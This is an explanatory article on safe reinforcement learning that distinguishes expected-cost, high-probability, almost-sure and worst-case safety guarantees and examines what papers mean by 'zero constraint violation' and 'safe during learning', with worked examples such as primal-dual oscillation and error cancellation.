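# Expected-cost safety guarantees in reinforcement learning and how they are mistaken for worst-case guarantees

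## What can a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning promise?

In reinforcement learning, an expected-cost safety guarantee means that an agent's unsafe behaviour stays within a limit on average over all possible runs. A worst-case guarantee means that the limit holds in every run. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning proves expected-cost guarantees, but titles and abstracts often describe them with phrases such as "zero violation", "safe during learning" or "almost surely", and readers take these phrases to cover every run. An average limit can be exactly what a designer needs when harm adds up over thousands of runs, as with wear on a machine, but it is too weak when one bad run means a collision with a pedestrian.

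Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Many policies are random, meaning that they assign a probability to each action in a given state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit.

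Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A policy can have a high average reward and still occasionally fail disastrously. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters, during learning, deployment or both.

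### Costs, budgets and the constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. To represent danger, a designer adds a cost, a second number at each step that measures unsafe behaviour. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot touches a shelf and 0 otherwise. The step costs c(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action at step t, add up to the total cost of the episode:

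C = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)

The designer also sets a budget d, the limit on cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy that maximises expected total reward while it satisfies

E[C] ≤ d

This is the expected-cost constraint. With d = 5, the robot's policy satisfies it if the robot averages at most five shelf touches per episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) takes this average over the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the environment's random transitions. Many papers also multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later costs count for less.

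Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference for the model. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low loss probabilities and high throughput. Averages suit these quantities, which build up over long operation.

The model is also popular because it is convenient. Expected costs add up over steps in the same way as expected rewards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can therefore combine the two into one signal, reward plus a multiple of cost, and train on it with ordinary methods. When the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained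 MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a limit on the probability of a costly episode has neither property, because it depends on the whole course of the episode and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally not convex.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The expected-cost guarantee, E[C] ≤ d, is a statement about the mean of a distribution. The other three kinds concern the episodes themselves.

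A high-probability guarantee bounds the share of episodes that go over budget:

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, at least 99 episodes in 100 stay within the budget in the long run. Lu and Yi study this form for discounted costs. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar guarantee, in which the state must stay inside a safe set for the entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This is stricter than requiring the same probability at each step. If a policy is safe with probability 99% at each step, and the steps are independent, it stays safe for all 100 steps of a 100-step episode only about 37% of the time.

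An almost-sure guarantee sets the probability to one:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

A worst-case guarantee drops probability altogether. Let U be the set of models and disturbances that the assumptions allow, and let Ω be the set of all episodes that the policy can produce under any member of U. The condition is then

C(ω) ≤ d for every episode ω in Ω

García and Fernández illustrate the gap between average and worst case with an example from Matthias Heger's 1994 work, stated in rewards. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ. For a second policy, both are 310 + 2γ. A designer who compares only expected returns picks the first policy, which returns 1 more on average but can return 266 less than the second.

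Engineers obtain worst-case guarantees by building in knowledge of the system. In robust control, for example, they fix a bounded set of disturbances in advance and find a controller that works for all of them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that check each action before the agent takes it. The check computes a set that contains every state the action could lead to. The action passes if each of those states is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. If it fails, the method replaces it with a safe action or with the safe action nearest to it. Other methods let the agent choose only from safe actions.

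"Worst-case" also has a weaker meaning. In robust reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities can be any member of an uncertainty set, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines a policy's robust value as its worst-case expected cumulative reward. The worst case is taken over the models in the set, but the value within each model is still an average over episodes. Applying the same definition to cost therefore gives an expected-cost guarantee that holds for every model in the set.

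*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety guarantees by strength. Hard constraints, which hold at every step, are at the top, followed by constraints that hold with a stated probability. Limits on expected total cost are in the lowest level, "constraint satisfaction encouraged", along with methods that only penalise violations. The ranking suits robots that work near people, but it slightly understates the strength of an expected-cost constraint, because a proof that E[C] ≤ d bounds the policy's expected cost, which a penalty term alone does not do.

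Wachi and colleagues list seven formulations common in the literature. In the table, "total" means the sum over an episode, discounted in their definitions.

| Formulation | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | expected total cost ≤ d |
| State constraint | expected total number of steps in unsafe states ≤ d |
| Joint chance constraint | probability of entering any unsafe state during the episode ≤ δ |
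| Expected instantaneous cost | expected cost of step t ≤ dₜ, for every t |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | total cost ≤ d with probability one |
| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, fixed limit | cost of each step ≤ d with probability one |
| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, varying limit | cost of step t ≤ dₜ with probability one, for every t |

Several of these formulations are versions of one another. The state constraint is the expected cumulative constraint with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. An almost-sure limit on the total cost can be written as an almost-sure limit on each step, with each step's limit set to whatever remains of the budget. The list has no worst-case formulation in the sense above because the survey covers only constraints that involve an expectation or a probability. Wachi and colleagues observe that the almost-sure forms usually bring more safety and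 less reward.

### Which guarantee implies which

A worst-case guarantee implies an almost-sure guarantee with the same budget if the real environment is in the set U. An almost-sure guarantee implies a high-probability guarantee for every δ. It also implies the expected-cost guarantee, because the average of costs that never exceed d cannot exceed d.

A high-probability guarantee keeps an episode's cost within the budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not imply the expected-cost guarantee, because the few episodes that exceed the budget can be arbitrarily bad. If no episode's cost can exceed some maximum M, the expected cost is at most (1 − δ)d + δM. With d = 5, δ = 0.01 and M = 1,000, this bound is 14.95, almost three times the budget.

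Whether "almost surely" implies "in every run" depends on the kind of objective. An agent that flips a fair coin until it lands heads will finish with probability one, although an endless run of tails is possible. For safety objectives in finite models, the two are equivalent. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives this result for the objective of always staying within a set of states, and *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) uses the same equivalence. A breach of safety happens after finitely many transitions, and in a finite model every possible finite sequence of transitions has a probability above zero. So if breaches have probability zero, no possible run contains one. The same argument applies to a budget on nonnegative costs, because a run that exceeds the budget must do so after finitely many transitions.

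For other objectives, sure and almost-sure guarantees are not equivalent. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, examines when a strategy can secure one level of average payoff over stretches of a run surely (in all outcomes) and a higher level almost surely (with probability one). Even for safety objectives, the two guarantees are equivalent only within one fixed model. An almost-sure guarantee for a simulator is not a worst-case guarantee for a robot whose floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

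### Two policies with the same expected damage

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The agent has two actions. Going left adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode. Damage is the cost, and the budget is 5.

If the agent goes left with probability p each time, it makes an average of p/(1 − p) left moves before the episode ends. Reward grows with every left move, so the best p under the expected-cost constraint uses the whole budget. Setting p/(1 − p) = 5 gives p = 5/6. An episode has at least k units of damage if the agent goes left k times in a row, which has probability (5/6)ᵏ. The damage therefore exceeds the budget, reaching 6 or more, in (5/6)⁶ of episodes, or about 33%. It reaches 15 or more, three times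 the budget, in (5/6)¹⁵ of episodes, or about 6.5%. One episode in six ends immediately with no damage and no reward.

Under the probability-one constraint the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Every episode has five units of damage.

The steady and erratic policies both have an expected damage of 5 and an expected reward of 5. They are equally good by the two numbers a CMDP uses, and both satisfy the expected-cost constraint. Algorithms favour the erratic policy because they usually search among memoryless policies, which choose actions using only the current state. Under expected-cost constraints, memoryless policies can perform as well as policies that also use the past. In this example, the state never changes until the episode ends, so a memoryless agent cannot know how often it has gone left. The only memoryless policy that satisfies the probability-one constraint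 goes right immediately and earns nothing.

Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. A counter starts at 5 and drops by one with each unit of damage. The agent may take an action only if the counter is at least as large as the most damage that could still follow if the agent then acts as safely as possible. Calculating that amount requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The guarantee therefore holds even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, but it can fail if a single possible transition is overlooked.

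### How far an average limits a single episode

The 33% in the example is a property of that particular policy. For what an expected-cost limit implies in general, the tool is Markov's inequality, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. If costs are never negative, then for every positive number a

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C]/a

This holds because, if a share q of episodes each have a cost of at least a, those episodes contribute at least q × a to the average cost. The other episodes cannot bring the average below q × a because no episode has a negative cost.

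With an expected cost of 5, at most 5/6 of episodes, about 83%, can cost 6 or more, and at most a third can cost 15 or more. The example policy's rates are much lower, at 33% and 6.5%. But a policy that costs 6 in five episodes out of six and nothing in the sixth reaches the first bound, with an expected cost of exactly 5 and a cost above 5 in 83% of episodes. If costs need not be whole numbers, a policy can cost 5.01 in 99.8% of episodes and nothing in the rest, and still meet the expected-cost limit. A policy that costs 5,000 in one episode out of a thousand and nothing otherwise also meets it.

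An expected-cost limit with a positive budget does not by itself put a useful bound on the violation rate, the share of episodes that exceed the budget. It does limit how often costs far above the budget can occur. Within those limits, how trained policies distribute their costs in practice has to be measured. Chen and colleagues also note that a CMDP can tolerate safety violations in all trajectories. By violations they mean single unsafe events, and they are correct, because a budget of 5 allows up to five such events in every episode.

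Markov's inequality can also turn a weak guarantee into a strong one. If the cost is the number of unsafe steps in an episode and a = 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues derive this bound by adding up the probabilities for the individual steps. A designer who wants 95% of episodes to be free of unsafe steps can therefore set the budget at 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. Chen and colleagues state the same condition as a share of time. In a 100-step episode, the agent must spend an average of at least 99.95% of its time in the safe set.

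A policy can meet the 95% target without meeting the tightened expected-cost budget. For example, a policy that is unsafe at every step in 5% of its episodes and safe in the rest meets the target, but it averages five unsafe steps per episode, a hundred times the tightened budget. Enforcing the expected-cost limit in place of the target can therefore exclude acceptable policies and lose reward, and Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on that loss. The difference disappears when the budget is zero, because nonnegative costs that average zero are zero with probability one. The expected-cost guarantee is then an almost-sure guarantee.

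All of this assumes that costs are never negative. If safe steps can have negative costs, they can offset the costs of unsafe steps in other episodes, and the average no longer limits how often even the most extreme costs occur.

### What each guarantee leaves to specify

Each of the four formulas is incomplete until we specify what the average or probability is taken over, which policy the guarantee covers, at what time it holds and under which assumptions.

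The starting state, actions and transitions in an episode can all be random. Training is random too, because a learner sees only a random sample of what the environment can do. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these two sources of randomness separately. Its safety constraint limits expected cost and is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". A separate theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, over the randomness of learning and model sampling, that all the policies selected during training satisfy this constraint. The δ therefore relates to the risk that training selects a policy that violates the constraint, and doesn't measure the share of episodes whose cost exceeds d.

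Training also produces a sequence of policies. A theorem may cover every policy in the sequence, only the last iterate (the final policy), or only the average iterate (a mixture of all of them). The final policy may exceed a budget that the mixture stays within.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety once training has converged from those that try to guarantee it during training as well. Castellano and colleagues object that the usual methods for expected-cost limits meet those limits only asymptotically, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. Within an episode, a policy can respect an expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained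 Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) treats "anytime" constraints, which limit the cost accumulated up to each step, as a criterion separate from expected and almost-sure limits.

A safety theorem applies to a system only if the system meets its assumptions, and this is also true of stronger guarantees. The methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey apply only where there is a model that covers everything the real system might do. Designers also often weaken the specification, so that a collision does not count as a violation if another road user made it unavoidable. Lu and Yi assume that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state at will, that each action has a bounded number of possible outcomes, and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Mestres and colleagues used a method with proven safety bounds to train controllers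 for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that their implementation does not meet some of the assumptions behind the proofs.

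## What does "zero constraint violation" mean when a paper claims it?

In most theorems on safe reinforcement learning, "zero constraint violation" means that expected cost stays within the budget. "Violation" here is the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget, not an unsafe event such as a collision, so a policy can have zero violation and still cause collisions regularly. The theorems differ in which policies they cover: every policy used in training, all of them averaged together, or only the policy that training produces. Other papers use the phrase to report an experiment in which trained agents had no unsafe steps, or almost none.

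### Every policy used in training

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the strictest of the expected-cost definitions. Their agent learns over K episodes of H steps each. Before episode k it picks a policy πₖ, using what it has learned so far. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and V(πₖ) is the expected total cost of an episode under πₖ. For a budget d, zero violation means

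P(V(πₖ) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − δ

V(πₖ) is already an average over episodes, so δ covers only the risk that misleading data lead the agent to run a policy whose expected cost is over the budget.

Liu and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that must not cross the middle of the road. Suppose that an episode has 100 steps, each step on the wrong side costs 1, and the budget is 10. A policy that picks a side at the start of each episode and stays there, choosing the wrong side with probability 0.1, has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10. This equals the budget, so the policy has zero violation. If an agent ran this policy for 10,000 training episodes, it would drive entirely on the wrong side in about 1,000 of them, yet all of its training would count as free of constraint violation. A reader could easily expect a stronger guarantee from Liu and colleagues' stated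 aim of "absolute safety with high probability".

The definition is still demanding. It requires every policy to stay within the budget, starting with the first episode, which is a useful guarantee for a cost such as battery use. Most of the earlier algorithms used for comparison exceed the budget by a total that grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

### How OptPess-LP keeps expected cost within the budget

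The algorithm behind this result, OptPess-LP, needs a safe policy to start from. The designer supplies a policy π₀ and its expected cost c₀, which must be strictly below the budget. An upper bound on c₀ also works if it is below the budget.

After every episode the agent updates its estimates of the costs, rewards and transition probabilities. It also calculates how wrong each estimate could be. If the agent has taken an action N times in a given state at a given step, the margin of error is

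β = √(Z/N), with Z = log(16S²AHK/δ)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate stays within its margin throughout training.

The agent then adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost. One β covers the error in the cost itself. The remaining HSβ covers errors in the transition probabilities, since each of the S possible next states may be up to β more likely than estimated, and the rest of the episode can cost at most H from any of them. As a result, a policy's expected cost under the inflated costs and estimated transitions is never below its true expected cost.

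Finally, the agent solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose inflated expected cost is at most d. It also inflates the reward estimates, which encourages it to try actions it has rarely taken. At first, the margins are so wide that even π₀ may look unsafe. The agent therefore runs π₀ until π₀'s inflated cost drops below the midpoint between c₀ and d.

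Every step of the safety proof concerns expected cost. The chosen policy's inflated expected cost is at most d, and its true expected cost is no higher than the inflated one, so its true expected cost is also at most d.

This caution greatly delays exploration, even in a tiny problem. Suppose there are five states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a budget of 1 and a safe policy with an expected cost of 0.5. With δ = 0.05 and a billion training episodes, the inflation is 51β per step, or 510β per episode if the margins are equal. It must fall below 0.25 before the agent may try anything new. Since N cannot exceed the number of episodes so far, the agent has to repeat the safe policy for about 136 million episodes, even if its estimates are exactly right. The theorem shows that learning within an expected budget is possible, but the margins are impractical as they stand.

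Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for designers who know of no safe policy, with a weaker guarantee called "bounded" violation. The algorithm goes over the budget in early episodes, but the total excess stays below a constant however long training lasts. Unused budget in one episode can offset an excess in another when that total is calculated.

### The average over training

The same research group uses "zero" for a weaker property in a second paper. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, present an algorithm called PMD-PD-Zero, which produces a sequence of K policies. Costs lie between −1 and 1, and the constraint is V(π) ≤ 0, so any budget is already subtracted from the costs. The theorem is

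max{0, (1/K) Σₖ V(πₖ)} = 0

This holds whenever the average of the K expected costs is zero or less. If half of the policies have an expected cost of +1 and the other half −1, the formula gives zero even though the first half break the constraint. Under OptPess-LP's definition, each policy in the first half would be a violation.

PMD-PD-Zero aims for a stricter limit than the real one. Without a safety margin, the algorithm's average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so PMD-PD-Zero requires V(π) ≤ −b/K, with b large enough to absorb that excess. This works only if some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the designer knows how much room there is, and K is large enough for the margin to fit within that room. The algorithm must also calculate each policy's expected cost exactly. When the costs have to be estimated from sampled episodes, the theorem in the same paper bounds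 the average excess, with high probability, by a small number ε rather than zero.

### The policy that training produces

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, make a claim about the learned policy only. They write constraints the other way round, so that high values are good and the expected constraint value J must be at least zero. Their "Zero-Violation" theorem for the learned policy π̄ is

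E[J(π̄)] ≥ 0

J(π̄) averages over the episodes of one policy, and the outer E averages over training runs, each of which may produce a different policy. Suppose half of all training runs produce a policy with J = 0.1 and the other half produce one with J = −0.1. The theorem's condition holds, but a company that trains once and deploys the result has a 50% chance of deploying a policy that violates the constraint even when averaged over its episodes.

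This algorithm also uses a safety margin. Without one, Bai and colleagues can show only that the expected constraint value is at least −ε. If the algorithm instead aims for at least κ, with κ large enough, the expected value stays at or above zero despite the remaining error. The margin lowers the best achievable reward by at most κ/φ, where φ is the amount by which some policy can exceed the original requirement.

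Averages are the right thing to constrain in their experiment. A server handles a queue of customers and chooses its speed a, the probability of finishing a customer in one time slot. One of the two constraint values is 3 − 10a, which is +1 at the slowest speed, 0.2, and −5 at the fastest, 0.8. The server may work fast for a while if it works slowly often enough at other times, and no single fast slot does any harm. In their introduction, however, Bai and colleagues point to power systems and autonomous vehicles, where a good slot does not make up for a bad one because, they say, violations could be catastrophic.

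Tables that compare algorithms are the easiest place to omit what "zero" means. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) extends the margin method to large problems in which the policy may be a neural network. Its comparison table lists PMD-PD with "Zero" violation and a sample requirement of order 1/ε³, but these come from different results in the PMD-PD paper. The sample requirement comes from the theorem for sampled episodes, which allows an average excess of ε. The zero comes from PMD-PD-Zero, which needs exact expected costs.

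### No unsafe steps in experiments

Experimental papers use the phrase in something closer to its everyday sense. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a weakness in the usual cost signal. If the cost is 1 in a dangerous state and 0 elsewhere, the agent learns about danger only by getting into it. Once the agent has learned to stay safe, the cost is always 0 and no longer provides the information that kept it safe.

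Their algorithm, safe set actor-critic, replaces this signal with a safety index. The index rises as the agent gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster, so it gives a warning before contact. After each step, the index must either have dropped by a set amount or be below zero. This condition applies to individual states, and it is much closer to a worst-case requirement than a limit on expected total cost is.

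Ma and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a policy that meets this condition never violates the constraint if it starts in a safe state and a suitable action always exists. They separately prove that training converges to a local optimum in the limit. Neither result establishes that the network they had after finite training meets the condition, so only their experiments support the claim of zero violation.

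In four simulated navigation tasks, with five seeds each, the measured cost fell to zero after a few violations early in training. In a simulated left turn at a road junction, a cost rate of about 0.5% remained. Ma and colleagues attribute it to a flaw in the traffic simulator that occasionally made other cars drive into the agent's car after it had stopped. That is a plausible reason not to blame the policy, but the abstract reports zero violation "in all environments" even though there were collisions in the driving task.

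He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, asked why standard algorithms still have some cost even when the designer sets the cost budget to zero. They tested two of them on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep expected cost within the budget at every update. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and raises the penalty while cost is too high. Both brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but they still had some cost after training had settled when the budget was zero.

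A negative budget did not solve the problem. With a budget of −1, CPO reached zero cost but lost much of its reward, and PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as before. He et al. then used an automated search to find an additional cost function. They started with 50 random candidates, each a neural network with 41 parameters. They trained agents with every candidate, kept the 10% that led to the least unsafe behaviour, and varied these to produce the next generation. The winning function penalises the robot for being near a hazard, which in effect puts a safety margin around the hazard.

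With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violation in the navigation and pushing tasks with a simple robot, as measured by the average original cost per episode over five seeds. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violation, and CPO failed to learn the task. The abstract nevertheless claims zero violation in all environments. Even a measured average of zero cannot rule out rare failures, because the number of test episodes is finite.

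### When zero expected cost means no unsafe episodes

He and colleagues also remark that meeting a zero cost limit exactly, in expectation, is equivalent to being safe in every state. For costs that are never negative, this is correct up to events of probability zero. If E[C] = 0, Markov's inequality implies that an episode has probability zero of costing at least 1, at least 1/2, at least 1/3, and so on. Any positive cost is at least as large as one of these fractions, so the probability of any positive cost is zero. The same holds with discounting, because a positive cost stays positive when discounted.

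So when the budget is zero, the strong reading of "zero violation" is correct. The driving policy that chose the wrong side in one episode out of ten would fail the test, as would one that did so in one out of a million.

When costs cannot be negative, zero is the only budget at which zero violation means that nothing unsafe happens. The theorems for OptPess-LP, PMD-PD-Zero and the 2021 algorithm of Bai and colleagues don't apply at that budget. All three assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, and they use that gap for their safety margins, but no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

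The argument also holds only if the expected cost is exactly zero. With whole-number costs, an expected cost of 0.01 allows up to one episode in a hundred to be unsafe. If costs can be fractions, every episode could be unsafe, each with a cost of 0.01. In the hazard tasks in *AutoCost*, the cost of a step is how far the robot has gone into the hazard, so an average just above zero could come from one deep entry or many shallow ones.

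The argument fails if costs can be negative. A policy with a cost of −1 in 99% of episodes and +99 in the remaining 1% has an expected cost of zero. He and colleagues ran into this problem when they set the cost equal to the reduction in the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle, so that moving closer gave a positive cost and moving away a negative one. Without discounting, these costs add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot could therefore drive through a hazard and still have a total cost of zero if it finished as far from the nearest obstacle as it began. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian became safe with this cost function, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to the negative values.

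### Training for zero cost

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) build an algorithm for the zero-budget case, where the goal is to maximize reward among policies that almost surely never enter an unsafe state. Because costs are nonnegative, they can replace this safety requirement with an expected discounted cost of zero, which standard training methods can work with.

They object to positive budgets because no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. They also found that raising the budget of existing algorithms from 0 to 15 made the agents much less safe on the easier tasks, with little gain in reward.

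A zero budget is awkward to train for. In penalty methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, the penalty grows when cost is above the budget and shrinks when it is below. Cost can never be below zero, so the penalty can only grow, and the outcome depends heavily on its initial value. CPO concentrates on reducing cost while the policy is over the budget, and can end up with one that is fairly safe but achieves almost nothing.

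At each update, SB-TRPO considers only policies close to the current one and computes the largest reduction in expected cost available among them. It then picks the highest-reward policy that achieves at least a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments. Requiring only part of this reduction leaves some freedom to improve the reward while cost is still falling.

The main theorem covers an idealised version of this update, solved exactly, in a problem with finitely many states and actions. Under these conditions, expected cost converges to the lowest achievable level (zero if a zero-cost policy exists), and reward converges to the best available at that level. This guarantee holds in the limit, so after any finite number of updates the expected cost can still be positive and unsafe episodes can still occur.

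Wagner and colleagues ran an approximation of that update. Their algorithm trains a neural network on continuous states, replaces the exact problem with a local linear one, and estimates the direction of improvement from sampled episodes. A second theorem covers the local step but assumes exact gradients. It shows that a small enough step lowers expected cost unless the cost gradient is zero, but not that repeated steps bring expected cost to zero.

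The results on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, show how much this difference matters. The figures are averages over five seeds.

| Task | Share of episodes with no cost | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0 | 0.00028 |
| Car Circle | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Point Push | 0.79 | 8.0 |
| Car Push | 0.71 | 14 |
| Point Goal | 0.68 | 18 |
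| Car Goal | 0.66 | 18 |

On the two Goal tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal without entering hazards, about a third of episodes were unsafe even though the cost target was zero. The violations were also large. In Point Goal, 32% of episodes were unsafe and the average cost over all episodes was 18, so the unsafe episodes had an average cost of about 56. The 1.0 for Hopper Velocity must be rounded, because its average cost was above zero and so at least one episode had a cost.

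Other algorithms also incurred costs in some episodes. CPO incurred no cost in 86% of Point Goal episodes and 82% of Car Goal episodes, but its average reward was negative on both. C-TRPO, a related method, reached 88% and 89%, again with negative rewards. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures come partly from rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all of these methods. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with separate safeguards at deployment.

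## Does the guarantee hold during training or only at the end?

SB-TRPO's main theorem guarantees zero expected cost only in the limit, so the agent may run any number of unsafe policies before it gets there. That does little harm in a simulator, but a robot that learns on a factory floor runs every intermediate policy next to people. A phrase such as "safe during learning" can refer to several different guarantees.

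In the table, πₖ is again the policy the agent runs in episode k of K, V(πₖ) is its expected cost, and d is the budget.

| Guarantee | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in the limit | the excess of πₖ over d tends to zero as k grows | any excess before any given episode |
| Safe average iterate | (1/K) Σₖ V(πₖ) ≤ d | half of the policies far over budget |
| Safe last iterate | V(π_K) ≤ d | any excess before the final policy |
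| Bounded strong violation | Σₖ max{0, V(πₖ) − d} ≤ B | a few large excesses or many small ones |
| Safety of every policy | V(πₖ) ≤ d for every k | single episodes that cost more than d |

Strong violation sums only the positive excesses, so an episode under budget cannot offset one over budget. If the sum over K episodes is at most B, the average excess per episode is at most B/K. If B grows more slowly than K, the average excess therefore approaches zero as training gets longer.

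If every policy is safe, as Liu and colleagues prove for OptPess-LP, the other four guarantees follow. The average iterate can be safe when the last iterate is not, and vice versa. The most widely used algorithms for CMDPs tend to guarantee only that the average iterate is safe.

### How a primal-dual method works

These algorithms are called primal-dual methods, and PPO-Lagrangian is one of them. They put a price λ on cost, known as the Lagrange multiplier, and combine reward and cost in a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

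L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(V(π) − d)

Here R(π) is the policy's expected reward. Each round of training has two steps. The algorithm first changes the policy to increase L, using ordinary reinforcement learning. It then changes the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(V(π) − d)}

The step size η sets how fast the price rises when expected cost is over the budget and falls when it is under.

A delivery robot has a cost budget of 25 and two routes. The fast route earns 100 and costs 45, and the careful route earns 60 and costs 5. The best policy that meets the budget tosses a fair coin before each delivery to choose the route, for an expected cost of 25 and an expected reward of 80.

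For a given λ, the fast route is worth 100 − 45λ and the careful route 60 − 5λ, so the two are equal at λ = 1. Suppose λ starts at 0.9, η is 0.01, and the robot always takes the route that is worth more. It first takes the fast route, which is 20 over budget, so λ rises by 0.2 to 1.1. Now the careful route is worth more. It is 20 under budget, so λ drops back to 0.9 and the robot returns to the fast route. The expected cost alternates between 45 and 5 for as long as training lasts.

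A smaller step size does not help. With η = 0.001, λ changes by 0.02 at each update, but the costs are still 45 and 5. The robot never settles on the coin toss because at λ = 1 the two routes and every mixture of them are equally good, and at any other λ one of the routes is better than every mixture.

Real primal-dual methods usually move the policy only part of the way in each round, which makes the swings smoother and longer. The swings have a similar cause. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while cost is over the budget, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget. The policy then becomes too cautious, and it doesn't change course until the multiplier has fallen again.

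The price update also explains why the proofs produce averages. Each update leaves λ at least as large as its old value plus η(V(πₖ) − d). Adding up all K updates gives

Σₖ (V(πₖ) − d) ≤ (λ_final − λ_start)/η

The sum on the left is the net violation, so negative terms offset positive ones. A proof that λ stays bounded therefore bounds the net violation, but it does not bound the size of the swings, which can continue forever while λ stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

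### Error cancellation

If the robot alternates between expected costs of 45 and 5 for 1,000 episodes, half of its policies are 20 over the budget and half are 20 under it. The net violation is

500 × 20 − 500 × 20 = 0

and the strong violation is

500 × 20 = 10,000

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) drew attention to this difference and called it "error cancellations". They analysed four algorithms that learn in an unknown CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Two of them, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, solve a linear program before every episode, and for these they proved that strong violation grows at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. For the other two, which use a Lagrange multiplier, they could prove a √K bound only for the net violation, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

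Their net bound holds at every point in training, so an agent cannot far exceed the cost limit throughout the first half of a long training run and make up for it in the second half. It can still alternate between going over the limit and staying under it, as the robot does.

Cancellation is harmless when all episodes draw on one shared supply. If the robot's owner has bought 25,000 units of electricity for 1,000 deliveries, the alternating robot uses exactly that amount, and it doesn't matter which deliveries used more. Limiting the total is also right in bandits with knapsacks, a related family of problems mentioned by Efroni and colleagues, in which the agent has a fixed budget for all of learning and must stop when it runs out.

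Cancellation can also be harmless in a simulator if the user deploys the average iterate rather than the last. The agent then draws one of its K stored policies at random before each episode. For the robot, this is equivalent to the coin toss and has an expected cost of exactly 25. A user who draws one policy and keeps it has an even chance of getting the one that costs 45 in every episode.

The sum is misleading for physical damage, because a later safe episode does not undo damage done in an earlier episode. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode and drives overly cautiously in the next.

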